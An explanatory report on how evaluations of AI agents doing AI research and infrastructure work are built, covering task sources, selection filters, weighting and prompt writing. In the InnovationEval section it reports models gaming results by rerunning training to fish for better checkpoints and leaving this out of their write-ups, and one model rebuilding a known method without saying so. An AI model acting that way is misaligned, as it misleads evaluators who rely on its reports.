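*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses 54 merged changes that speed up model serving, 39 from vLLM and 15 from SGLang, a similar open-source framework. The agent receives a prompt identifying the bottleneck and has two hours to remove it. To succeed, it must come within 5% of the engineers' speed or beat it, and a language model must judge that it worked on the right part of the code. The second condition excludes lucky speedups, which made up as much as 20 percentage points of one agent's results.

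The four agents ranked very differently on the two frameworks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on vLLM (46.2%) and lowest on SGLang (26.7%). GPT-5 in a harness called TRAE scored lowest on vLLM (17.9%) and highest on SGLang (86.7%). The difference between them on SGLang, 13 tasks against 4, is too large to be mere chance. The harness also mattered, since Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.0% on SGLang when it ran in TRAE.

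*Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) contains 85 tasks built from pull requests, issues, existing code and research papers. Each task runs on one GPU. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 36.53% overall, with 37.2% on tasks confined to a single low-level routine, 21.6% on larger changes to a repository, and 62.9% on open-ended optimization.

These percentages are not shares of work completed. On the optimization tasks, an agent gets nothing for matching the engineers. If r is the speedup from the reference solution and s is the agent's speedup, then

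score = ln(s/r) / ln(r)

with zero as the minimum and 1 as the maximum. Suppose the engineers made a program 1.5 times as fast. An agent that does the same scores 0, one that makes it 1.8 times as fast scores 0.45, and a full score requires a speedup of 2.25. An agent that could do all the engineers' optimization work exactly as well as they did would score zero on every one of these tasks.

Speed measurements can also depend on the machine. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen and Sun (2026) reran the reference patches from three similar benchmarks on different machines. The patches met the benchmark's own standard every time for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, but for only 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. Chen and Sun did not test ISO-Bench or Φ-Bench. Ding and colleagues required each reference solution to be at least 10% faster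 than the starting code on their own hardware, which removes the least reliable cases.

### InnovationEval tests a research project

In the tasks described so far, someone has already decided what to build. The research group Epoch AI created InnovationEval to test whether agents can also come up with a new technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results from this evaluation, which so far has one task. The agent has to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compares the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

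Two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for gains outside the rules and for the method slowing training. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention it. An evaluator who trusted the write-ups would have recorded both results as successes.

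InnovationEval is a partial stand-in for developers' research, since developers also work on better training methods. It can't replace an evaluation built from merged changes, because it tests one long project rather than a range of engineering work. The comparison is also demanding because researchers mostly publish ideas that worked. An agent has to match a known success, even though many human projects with the same budget would have failed.

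Related studies suggest that the results depend on how much of the research question the agent receives. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and a separate agent to write the code, so the models only had to design experiments and interpret the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert, using computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

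Published papers also become less useful as test material once models have been trained on them. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. A developer could instead use an unpublished discovery of its own, which would stay useful for testing new models as long as the developer kept it out of their training data.

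### How well public code represents a developer's work

The argument for using open-source code as a stand-in is that the engineering problems are largely the same. A developer that trains a model on thousands of GPUs has to divide the work between them, limit communication and save memory, and Megatron-LM's engineers work on the same problems. Many companies also use public frameworks directly. Outsiders can inspect and rerun tasks built from open-source code, so they can find faults and compare models from different companies under the same conditions, which they can't do with OpenAI PRs.

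Scale is the most obvious difference. InfraDev runs on eight GPUs, so an agent won't meet problems that appear only when thousands of GPUs run together for weeks, such as frequent hardware failures. OpenRSI, an open research community, has previewed larger tasks based on public model-development projects, which need from 5,815 to 20,864 GPU-hours per run. The largest would occupy one of InfraDev's eight-GPU machines for more than three months, and few outside groups can afford that.

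Frontier developers also use private hardware and libraries, and tests on public frameworks can't show how an agent would do with tools it has never seen. OpenAI, for example, tests models on writing low-level code for its own chips. Developers' staff also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. Open-source projects need more written explanation because strangers contribute to them, and InfraDev's prompts add still more. An agent that does well with this information might do much worse with a one-line internal ticket.

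Models have also seen far more public code than confidential code. They may have seen the changes they have to reproduce, and even if they haven't, they probably know how vLLM is organized. Ding and colleagues block the agent's internet access. Deng and colleagues tell their agent not to look up the original pull request but don't describe blocking access.

Detailed prompts and exposure to the public code make public scores overestimate success on internal work. Including only changes of more than 1,000 lines has the opposite effect, because most internal tickets are smaller. Nobody can know in advance which effect is larger, so a score of 38.9% on InfraDev is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how well GPT-6 Sol could do inside OpenAI.

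The ISO-Bench rankings are the strongest evidence against simply substituting open-source code for confidential code. If results don't carry over from one public serving framework to another, they may not carry over to a private one either. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In public repositories, about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests take to resolve lies between repositories, and that variation is 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's. This is only indirect evidence about ability, because time to resolution depends on reviewers as well as code quality.

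### Comparing matched public and internal tasks

A developer could test whether open-source code is a good substitute for its confidential code by running the same models on tasks from both. It would choose merged changes from a public framework and from its own code, and match them on size, type of work, number of GPUs and the time they took its engineers. It would then prepare both sets the same way and run them with the same harness.

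*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a formula for a similar comparison, between a public test and a matched set of tasks that nobody has released:

gap(m) = score(m, public) − score(m, matched control)

where m is the model. With internal tasks as the control, a gap of 15 points would mean that the public score overstates the model's success on the developer's matched tasks by that much. If the gap were about the same for every model, outsiders could correct public scores for it. If the models changed places, as they did between vLLM and SGLang, no single correction would work.

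The gap alone wouldn't show whether a model did better on public code because the code was in its training data or because the work was easier. A third set containing public changes merged after the models' training ended would help separate these explanations. Lower scores on newer public changes than on older ones would suggest the models had memorized answers. Any remaining difference between the newer public changes and equally recent internal ones would come from other features of the code and the work, including the models' general familiarity with the public project.

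*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark for ordinary software engineering, has 731 tasks from public repositories, 276 from startups' private code, and 858 that its makers keep secret to check later for overfitting, which is improvement on the test without a matching improvement in ability. They publish results for the startup tasks but not the tasks themselves. An AI developer could likewise keep its tasks private and release only the scores.

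The comparison would need many more tasks than InfraDev has. With 36 tasks on each side and success rates near 40%, the margin of error on the gap would be about 23 percentage points. With 200 on each side, it would be about 10 points.

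## Choosing which work items become tasks

A developer's staff complete far more work than can be turned into tasks. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta narrowed tens of thousands of code changes to an evaluation of 132 tasks, called Harvest. The best of five models solved 58.2% of the tasks. Whether it could have handled the same share of the original changes depends on how Meta filtered out the rest.

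### Tickets, merged changes and nominations

Tickets record what people wanted done, including jobs that someone tried and abandoned. An agent that took over the team's work would face those jobs too. But an abandoned ticket has no reference change, so evaluators must decide what counts as success, and they may not know whether the job was possible. Tickets also miss work that nobody writes down, such as a five-minute repair to a settings file or a week spent on a hunch.

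Merged changes are easier to use because each comes with an accepted answer and often with tests, but they leave out work that failed. Suppose a team merges changes for 70 of its 100 tickets and abandons the other 30. An agent that can complete 60% of the 70 and none of the 30 would score 60% on the merged changes but complete only 42% of the tickets. Merged changes also miss much of the work that ends in something other than code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives incident response as an example.

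Staff can nominate any work, including a diagnosis or a plan that produced no code. But people tend to propose what they remember, and few will think of the routine chores that may fill most of their week. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks "with a heavy bias towards my own work". The AI failed all three, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Ho had looked for tasks that would expose important weaknesses in AI, so the result is poor evidence about the rest of his job.

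Meta used a newer source, the logs of engineers' conversations with a coding assistant, which preserve each request exactly as the engineer typed it. However, Meta matched conversations to merged changes by tracking which AI-written code remained in the final version. If the assistant failed and the engineer started again by hand, the job probably never entered the pool, so the method favors work an AI had already done at least partly right.

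Jha and colleagues also dropped every change that took more than one conversation, and for this first version they kept only conversations with a single request. Longer exchanges are common. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions from users of JetBrains programming software, a third of which had at least three user messages. In those sessions, people moved between asking questions about the code, planning, reviewing and running things. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) offers a way to keep such work by grouping all sessions that serve one engineering goal into a single task.

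### Merged changes mostly cover one phase of research

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* says that evaluations of AI research ability began "in a piecemeal fashion", from tasks that seemed intuitively relevant. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a more systematic starting point, modeled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher includes tasks as broad as analyzing problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI instead lists more than sixty specific tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle.

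The examples in this table are invented.

| Category | Example | What it usually leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose which of three training ideas gets the GPUs next month | A message or meeting note |
| Design | Plan an experiment that separates two explanations for a result | An experiment plan |
| Build | Write the code that runs the experiment | A merged change |
| Run | Restart a training job after a hardware failure | Logs, perhaps an incident report |
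| Analyze | Find out why the new model got worse at arithmetic | Charts and a notebook |
| Communicate | Explain the result to the team that will use it | A memo |

Only Build work regularly ends in a merged change. Work in the other categories sometimes does, for example when an analysis uncovers a bug and somebody fixes it. But if the task's prompt describes the fix, the task doesn't test the analysis.

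Selecting tasks only from code changes leaves out much of the work in the Run category, which Epoch AI divides into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping the service reliable for users. An engineer might spend a whole night on any of these without changing a line of code. Leaving this work out could raise or lower the score, since OpenAI estimates that agents do well at monitoring training runs but poorly at writing the code that serves models.

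Epoch AI warns against "streetlighting", which means extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. A developer could guard against it by labeling a random month of its staff's work with the sixty-odd tasks, then checking which labels are missing from its evaluation. Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI is not used) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). These ratings are the group's own judgments, so a developer can use them to decide where to look but not as a substitute for testing.

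The list has its own gaps. Epoch AI compiled it from published literature and brainstorming, and asks readers to report missing tasks. It also acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of what people do today would miss.

### How the usual filters change the score

Once evaluators have a pool of work items, they discard the ones that are hard to use. Each filter has a practical reason, and most remove work that is difficult for agents.

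| Filter | What it tends to remove | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Has tests | Exploratory code and results that are hard to check | Raises it |
| Runs cheaply | Faults that appear only on many GPUs or in long runs | Raises it |
| Has a clear description | Jobs where working out the goal is part of the work | Raises it |
| Is below a maximum size | Large features and reorganizations | Raises it |
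| Is above a minimum size | Routine fixes | Lowers it |
| Contains no secrets | Unreleased methods and security problems | Probably raises it |
| Current models fail it | Whatever those models can already do | Lowers it, most of all for those models |

Hong and colleagues tested models on their own organization's work and found some evidence for the first and third rows. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. A filter that keeps only well-specified, testable work selects the kind of work the models are good at.

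The effect of removing secret work items is less certain. A developer may exclude them so that more of its staff, or outside reviewers, can see the tasks. Removing them should raise the score, because secret projects probably contain the methods that models know least about. But if the developer excludes a whole confidential folder, it also loses the spelling corrections and other easy changes inside, which should lower the score.

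Automatic filters also make mistakes, which can mostly affect one kind of work. At Meta, a language model read each request and decided whether tests could check the result. Jha and colleagues examined 50 requests it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Three of the accepted requests were untestable, and ten of the rejected ones were testable. In five of those ten, the filter had mistaken a request for new code, such as "Can you add some logs", for a request to investigate a bug. An evaluation built with this filter would therefore contain too few jobs that start with debugging.

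Jha and colleagues calculate that the filter finds 82% of testable requests, but their sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected requests. If the filter rejected 700 of every 1,000 requests with the same error rates, it would keep 282 testable requests and reject 140, so it would find only 67%.

The order of the filters affects which tasks remain. Meta initially ran every candidate test once and then asked a model which tests were relevant to the change, which left 108 tasks. When it checked relevance before running the tests, it got 132 tasks, including some in programming languages that the earlier set lacked. The new order kept all of the earlier set's fixes to types, builds and code style, but only 60% of the tasks that removed unused code.

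Meta also lost changes because of their age. To recreate the starting point, it reversed each change on the current codebase, which fails if other engineers have since edited the same lines. Changes to the most frequently edited code are therefore the most likely to be lost, and more are lost every month.

### Two studies with opposite size limits

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only merged changes that affect code, not just documentation or settings, and that span at most 100 lines and five files. It takes up to 15 changes from each of 10 public repositories, 124 in all. Deng and colleagues drew their InfraDev tasks from public AI infrastructure and required at least 1,000 lines, so both studies exclude changes of 500 lines.

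Each limit suits its purpose. Lulla and colleagues tested whether a file of instructions for agents saves time by running the same agent on the same task with and without the file. Small changes kept the runs short and repeatable. The median run took 70 seconds with the file and 99 without it, far less time than InfraDev's runs. The size limit doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the result may not hold for larger jobs. Lulla and colleagues also did not systematically check whether the agents' changes were correct, so their study has no success rate to compare with InfraDev's.

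Harvest had no such limits, and its mean change size is misleading. The median change was 39 lines, but one change of 77,879 lines raised the mean to 698. The mean of the other 131 changes was about 109 lines. A maximum of 100 lines would keep more than half of Harvest's changes, while a minimum of 1,000 would keep very few.

Line counts are also only a rough guide to difficulty. A program can rename a function in hundreds of places within seconds, while the six-line fix for the crashing training job took most of an afternoon. To control difficulty, evaluators would do better to use the time the work took, if they have that data.

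### Discarding tasks that current models can do

Evaluators often remove tasks that current models already solve, because easy tasks do little to distinguish strong models from each other. OpenAI did this with FrontierScience, a set of science questions it released in December 2025. Experts wrote those questions for the evaluation, but the filter would have the same effect on tasks taken from finished work.

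*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has two parts, with separate rules for questions that models answered well. The first part has short-answer questions in the style of science olympiads. If an internal OpenAI model answered one correctly, the writer had to change it. The second part has research problems that should take a scientist at least three to five hours, graded on a ten-point scale. If a model scored highly on one of these, the writers discarded the problem or changed it significantly. A final expert review reduced more than 700 questions to a public set of 160.

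OpenAI used internal models to screen the questions in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), and it expects the evaluation to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". GPT-5.2 still had the highest score on the olympiad questions, 77%, one point ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its lead might have been larger on unfiltered questions, but OpenAI doesn't say which internal models it used, so readers can't tell how similar they were to GPT-5.2 or how much the filter lowered its score.

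The bias can be large even when the models are equally capable. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks, including 45 that both solve. If the evaluators discard every task that A solves, A scores zero on the remaining 40, while B solves 15 of them, or 37.5%. A developer that screens tasks with its own model and then compares that model with competitors' models biases the comparison against its own.

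The same filter can hide progress over time. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. On the five remaining categories of work, the best models met an average of 65% of the standards that the organization sets for its staff. Including chart-making as a sixth category, at close to 100%, would have raised the average to about 71%. The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. That result excludes the chart-making task, on which a model had already met the standard.

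Evaluators can avoid this by keeping solved tasks on the list and counting them as solved. They don't have to rerun every easy task on every model, because a small random sample is enough to check that newer models can still do them.

### A worked example of uneven selection

Suppose a developer's engineers merged 1,000 changes last quarter, 700 small and 300 large. The filters keep 70 of the small changes but only 3 of the large ones, because large changes more often need many GPUs or lack complete tests. The agent can solve 80% of the small changes and 20% of the large ones, both before and after filtering.

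On average, the agent will solve 56 of the 70 small tasks and 0.6 of the 3 large ones, or 56.6 out of 73, for a score of about 78%. It could solve 560 small changes and 60 large ones across all 1,000, so its true rate is 62%. The filters have raised its score by about 16 percentage points.

Survey statisticians correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, in which each item counts in proportion to how unlikely it was to be selected:

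estimate = Σ(yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the agent solved item i and 0 if it didn't, and πᵢ is the item's chance of selection. Small changes had a 70 in 700 chance, or 0.1, so each one selected counts 10 times. Large changes had a 3 in 300 chance, or 0.01, so each one selected counts 100 times. The weighted total of solved tasks is 56 × 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 620, out of 70 × 10 + 3 × 100 = 1,000, which gives 62% again. This estimate counts every change equally, regardless of how long it took or how valuable it was.

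The correction is right on average, but any single result may be far off, because 300 large changes now depend on three tasks. An agent can't solve 0.6 of a task. If it solves 80% of the small tasks as expected, the estimate depends on the large ones as follows:

| Large tasks solved | Chance of this result | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 51% | 56% |
| 1 of 3 | 38% | 66% |
| 2 of 3 | 10% | 76% |
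| 3 of 3 | 1% | 86% |

The margin of error is about 15 percentage points after also allowing for luck on the small tasks. If the evaluators had chosen 51 small and 22 large changes, in proportion to the original 1,000, the same number of tasks (73) would have given a margin of about 9 points without any weighting.

Weighting also assumes that the surviving changes are typical of their group. Here, the three large ones survived because they had good tests and ran on few GPUs, so they may well be easier than the other 297. If the agent could solve only 10% of all large changes, the true rate would be 59%, but the weighted estimate would still average 62%. Weighting cannot correct for leaving out work that had no chance of selection, such as a night of monitoring that left no code.

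### Drawing tasks before filtering them

Evaluators should decide what the score will represent before they look for tasks. They start by writing down the sampling frame, which is the full list of work items that tasks can be drawn from. It might include every ticket that five named teams opened between April 1 and June 30, regardless of outcome, plus every incident report and every merged change without a ticket. They should fix this list before running any model on the work, and link each ticket to its changes so that the same job isn't counted more than once.

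The evaluators then divide the list into groups (strata), such as small and large jobs in each of Epoch AI's six categories, and draw at random within each group so that the sample includes enough large jobs to measure. They can deliberately take more from a rare group, because they know each item's chance of selection and can weight the results accordingly.

Evaluators try to turn items into tasks only after choosing them. Some attempts will fail, and evaluators should log each failure with its reason, such as "needs 512 GPUs for two days" or "nobody saved the training data". They can then calculate how much the exclusions could affect the score. Suppose they draw 100 items and prepare 80, and the agent solves 48 of those, or 60%. Its score on all 100 would be between 48%, if it failed all 20 missing items, and 68%, if it solved them all.

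The filters removed 927 of the 1,000 changes above, so the same calculation gives a range of about 6% to 98%. Weighting narrows that range only if we assume that the excluded changes resemble the remaining ones. Preparing a small random sample of the excluded changes as tasks, however much work that takes, would test this assumption.

Evaluators can also compare the finished set of tasks with the original list of work items. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) examined 2,487 tasks from five collections and found differences between every pair, though all five test similar Python work. It advises teams to compare an evaluation's coverage with the changes they have completed. If debugging makes up a third of a team's work but only a tenth of its evaluation tasks, the team can find that gap before running a model.

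### When to ask staff for their hardest work

Random selection is a poor way to find rare problems. If one work item in 200 is the kind that stops a major project, a random draw of 100 items has a 61% chance of including none. Yet these items may matter most when a developer wants to know whether an agent could run research without its staff. The people who solved such problems can identify them, and asking those people takes far less work than drawing thousands of items at random.

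Nominations are suited to testing whether an agent can do the hardest work staff can identify. As with OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the score on nominated tasks doesn't measure the share of all work the agent can do, so evaluators should report it separately from the score on the random sample.

Evaluation builders can reduce the bias by changing how they ask staff for problems. A general call for good test problems will bring in favorite stories from people who like telling them. Asking everyone on a team for the hardest thing they finished in March, with their notes and calendar open, makes it more likely that quieter colleagues and less dramatic problems will be included. Staff should answer before anyone tries the problems on a model. Otherwise they may drop the problems the model solves, and the evaluation will again be biased against that model.

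## Turning a terse ticket into a prompt

Once evaluators have chosen a work item, they have to tell the agent what to do. The original ticket often isn't enough, because its author wrote it for colleagues who already knew the background. For example, an engineer might write, "Small model's scores dropped again, pls fix before Friday."

The engineer who took this ticket knew much more than was in it. A chat thread showed that only the arithmetic score had dropped. According to a dashboard, it fell from 61% to 48% on Tuesday night, when the team switched to a newly trained version of the model. A colleague remembered that last time, somebody had gone back to the older version. That wouldn't work now because Friday's run depended on the new one.

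She compared the two versions' answers and found that the new model was just as good at arithmetic but had started writing large numbers with commas. The program that checks answers expected "1024" and marked "1,024" wrong, so she changed it to ignore commas inside numbers.

The evaluators could turn this into three very different prompts.

| Version | Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | Small model's scores dropped again, pls fix before Friday. | Guessing which scores and what changed, unless the agent can search the chat and the dashboard |
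| Enough | The small model's arithmetic score fell from 61% to 48% on Tuesday night, when we switched to the new version. Its other scores didn't change. Find the cause and fix it. We need to keep the new version. | Diagnosis and repair |
| Too much | The answer checker marks "1,024" wrong when it expects "1024". Make it remove commas from numbers before comparing them. | Carrying out a fix that somebody else worked out |

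A good prompt must give the agent enough information that a correct solution won't fail because of a missing detail, while leaving all of the work to the agent.

These demands can conflict. Suppose the engineer also added a count called "comma_answers" to the results file, and her test looks for it. No agent would guess that name, so a fair prompt would have to include it, but the name gives away the cause. The evaluators should remove the count from the test.

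The prompt doesn't have to mention details that a careful engineer would notice, though. A careless fix would delete every comma, and the checker would then accept "123" when the right answer is the list "1,2,3". A careful engineer would see that some expected answers are lists, so it is fair to fail an agent that makes this mistake. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* similarly distinguishes ambiguity that an agent can resolve by studying nearby code from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer.

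### A procedure for writing the prompt

1. List every name and behavior the tests rely on, including file locations, output formats and the exact wording of messages. *SWE-rebench V2* produces part of this list automatically, by extracting the functions and classes that each task's tests use.
2. State each one as a requirement, unless a competent engineer could infer it from the code. If a requirement would reveal the solution, change the test instead.
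3. Remove the method. Describe what is wrong or what the code should do, but not how to do it.
4. Ask an engineer who didn't do the original work to attempt the task from the prompt alone, or at least to review it.
5. Compare the prompt with the finished change, and delete any hint that the writer could only have learned from that change.

Removing the method is harder when the ticket contains a guess, such as "I think the new data is broken". *XYEval* (2026) uses a language model to split each SWE-bench Verified issue into an objective description of the problem and the user's diagnosis or suggested fix. Evaluators can split tickets the same way. But there is a good case for keeping the guess if the original engineer saw it, because deciding whether to believe it was part of her job.

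The choice of reviewer also matters. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, four engineers checked task descriptions based on their own past work. They accepted the description in all 52 reviews that reached that stage, and called it an exact match in 85% of them. People who did the work can confirm that a prompt describes it faithfully, but they may fill in missing information from memory without noticing, and a newcomer is more likely to spot the gap. If human attempts are too expensive, an AI agent can try the task first. The same paper used such a "blind solver" to find tests that rejected valid solutions.

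To keep out hints, they also cited a message for each requirement, in which the developer asked for something or approved an AI's proposal. They used the finished change only to confirm which of these requests the developer and the AI had completed. Evaluators who work from tickets could cite chat messages and meeting notes in the same way, and treat any requirement without a source as a possible leak from the answer.

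Turning a terse ticket into a prompt only works if the writer reads the whole conversation. For 34 tasks that took several sessions, descriptions covered an average of 26% of the requirements when based on the developer's first message, 54% when based on the first session, and 75% when based on all sessions.

### How two benchmarks dealt with unclear prompts

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI discarded tasks with unclear prompts instead of rewriting them. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three checking each one. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a severe problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, with many tasks in both groups.

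In one of the faulty tasks, a user of the scikit-learn library noticed that a setting called "copy" did nothing and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the code to show a warning with specific wording, including the version in which the setting would be removed. The developers had agreed on that wording in a later discussion that the agent couldn't see.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the filtered set. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% in the filtered set. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed impossible tasks.

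Even this much checking missed many faults. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model often failed them. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In 18.8% of the 138, the tests checked for something the prompt didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three issues in a mathematics library. The prompt described only one issue, but the tests covered all three.

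*SWE-Bench Pro* rewrote its prompts to include a problem statement in the style of an issue, a list of requirements based on the tests and, where needed, the names and inputs of new functions. In one task, the agent must make Google Books a backup source of information for Open Library, an online book catalog. One requirement is that the program should log a warning and skip a book if Google returns more than one match.

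The requirements are supposed to describe behavior without prescribing an implementation, but some come very close to code. One specifies which list in which file must include "google_books", which is practically a line of the solution.

To measure the effect of these additions, the researchers gave two models the problem statement alone. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to the tests, which accept only a narrow range of solutions and reject valid ones that use different names. Neither this result nor InfraDev's similar comparison shows how well an agent can work from a short description, because nobody separated wrong solutions from unfairly rejected ones.

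Rewritten prompts can still be flawed. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, some because the prompt omitted a requirement or pointed toward the wrong behavior. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% were unsolvable. Tasks written from scratch can also have unclear prompts. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, whose makers wrote and reviewed their own prompts, and found that in 29 of its 113 tasks, the reference solution met a requirement that the prompt didn't state and that most otherwise successful models skipped.

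### REAP keeps requests as people typed them

Meta's REAP, the system that produced the Harvest evaluation, leaves developers' messages to the coding assistant unchanged. Jha and colleagues argue that a prompt reconstructed from a ticket or a description of the code change loses the tone of a real request and may no longer match what the developer meant.

Many of the messages would puzzle an outsider. They use unexplained internal names, refer to earlier changes by number, or ask the agent to find an existing example and copy its pattern. One begins with "the power search filter is not working properly" and asks the agent to make it work like the code in another file.

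REAP doesn't edit these messages, so it has to filter out the ones it can't use. After matching each conversation to a merged change, it works in three stages:

1. It removes unsuitable requests. These include automated messages and requests that tests can't check. They also include requests that mention the finished change by number, such as "address the CI failure on diff D123", because the agent could look up the answer with Meta's internal tools.
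2. An AI agent reads the tests that might be affected by the change and keeps those with a real connection to it. In a check of 50 cases, it agreed with the researchers' final judgment in 43. The two researchers had initially agreed with each other in only 70% of cases.
3. REAP runs each remaining test three times on the old code and keeps it only if the third run fails. The first two runs are warm-ups, since they often fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the code.

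Of the 132 tasks that remained, half had only one test that distinguished the old code from the new. Five models each attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about one percentage point behind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly worse, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 42.9%, about 15 points below Opus 4.6.

An agent can get some of the missing background from tools instead of the prompt. Jha and colleagues tried adding files in which Meta's developers explain the conventions of their code. The files raised the score by 6.4 percentage points with a basic harness, but didn't help with a harness that had about three times as many tools, including better code navigation and a search of internal knowledge. A short request is therefore fairer to an agent that can look up what a colleague would know.

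Harvest is a weaker test of unclear requests than its prompts suggest, because every request in it was clear enough for the assistant to write code that the developer kept. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their filters drop ambiguous requests and that the remaining tasks are probably better specified than Meta's usual work. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, 87.6% of tasks depended on something the developer added or changed after the first message, though those tasks were larger than most of Harvest's.

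### Fair grading or realistic requests

The reason to rewrite a ticket is to put everything the tests require into the prompt, so that an agent fails only if it has done something wrong. Otherwise, a low score may just show that the agent lacked details from the team's chat.

The argument for keeping the request short is that working out what someone wants is a large part of an engineer's job. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, keeps the task descriptions in its evaluation short to match how developers talk to agents. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task that consists of an error report and the word "fix". The prompts in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* are a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and the agent has to infer what the code's maintainers would want.

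But some of the developers surveyed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) write detailed requests with file names, function names and error messages, and one described "overexplaining in a LOT of detail". A full prompt is realistic for people who work this way, but the time spent writing it reduces the time the agent saves. If a two-hour job needs a prompt that takes 40 minutes to write, the agent can save at most 80 minutes.

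A developer that wants to know how much work it could hand to agents without supervision should therefore care most about their score on the original tickets. To find out why agents fail, it also needs their score on the rewritten ones. It can get both by running each task with both versions. If an agent solves 60% of tasks with the rewritten tickets and 35% with the originals, the 25-point difference estimates how much it loses by having to work out the request.

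This estimate is valid only if the grading is fair to both versions. Either the tests must not require names that appear only in the full prompt, or reviewers must judge the results instead. The agent also needs access to the chat and dashboards as they were when the engineer started, because later messages may discuss the solution.

Evaluators can also find out which parts of a prompt matter. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) studied cost using ten versions of the description for each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. Seven of the versions each left out one section, such as the edge cases or the success criteria. The same method would work for success rates.

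### Letting the agent ask questions

A middle way is to give the agent the short ticket and let it ask for what is missing, as a new colleague would. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A language model shortened each issue to describe the general problem without the details needed to solve it. Another model played the user. It answered the agent's questions using the full issue, and if the answer wasn't there, it said it didn't have the information.

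When agents had to ask questions, their success rates rose by up to 74% compared with the shortened issue alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

When models could choose whether to ask questions, most chose badly. Without encouragement, they almost never asked. When told that its success depended on having all the details, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 82% of the shortened issues and only 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions.

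The shortened issues were vaguer than most real ones, which tend to contain error messages and bits of code even when they leave out something important. The researchers also gave the simulated user information from the finished fix, so it could tell agents which files to change. A simulated colleague should have only the ticket, the chat and whatever else people knew before the work began.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), is a harder test. It uses tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and a database benchmark. People created three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. Most gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. The agent can ask a simulated person, who answers questions about the gaps and calls any other question irrelevant.

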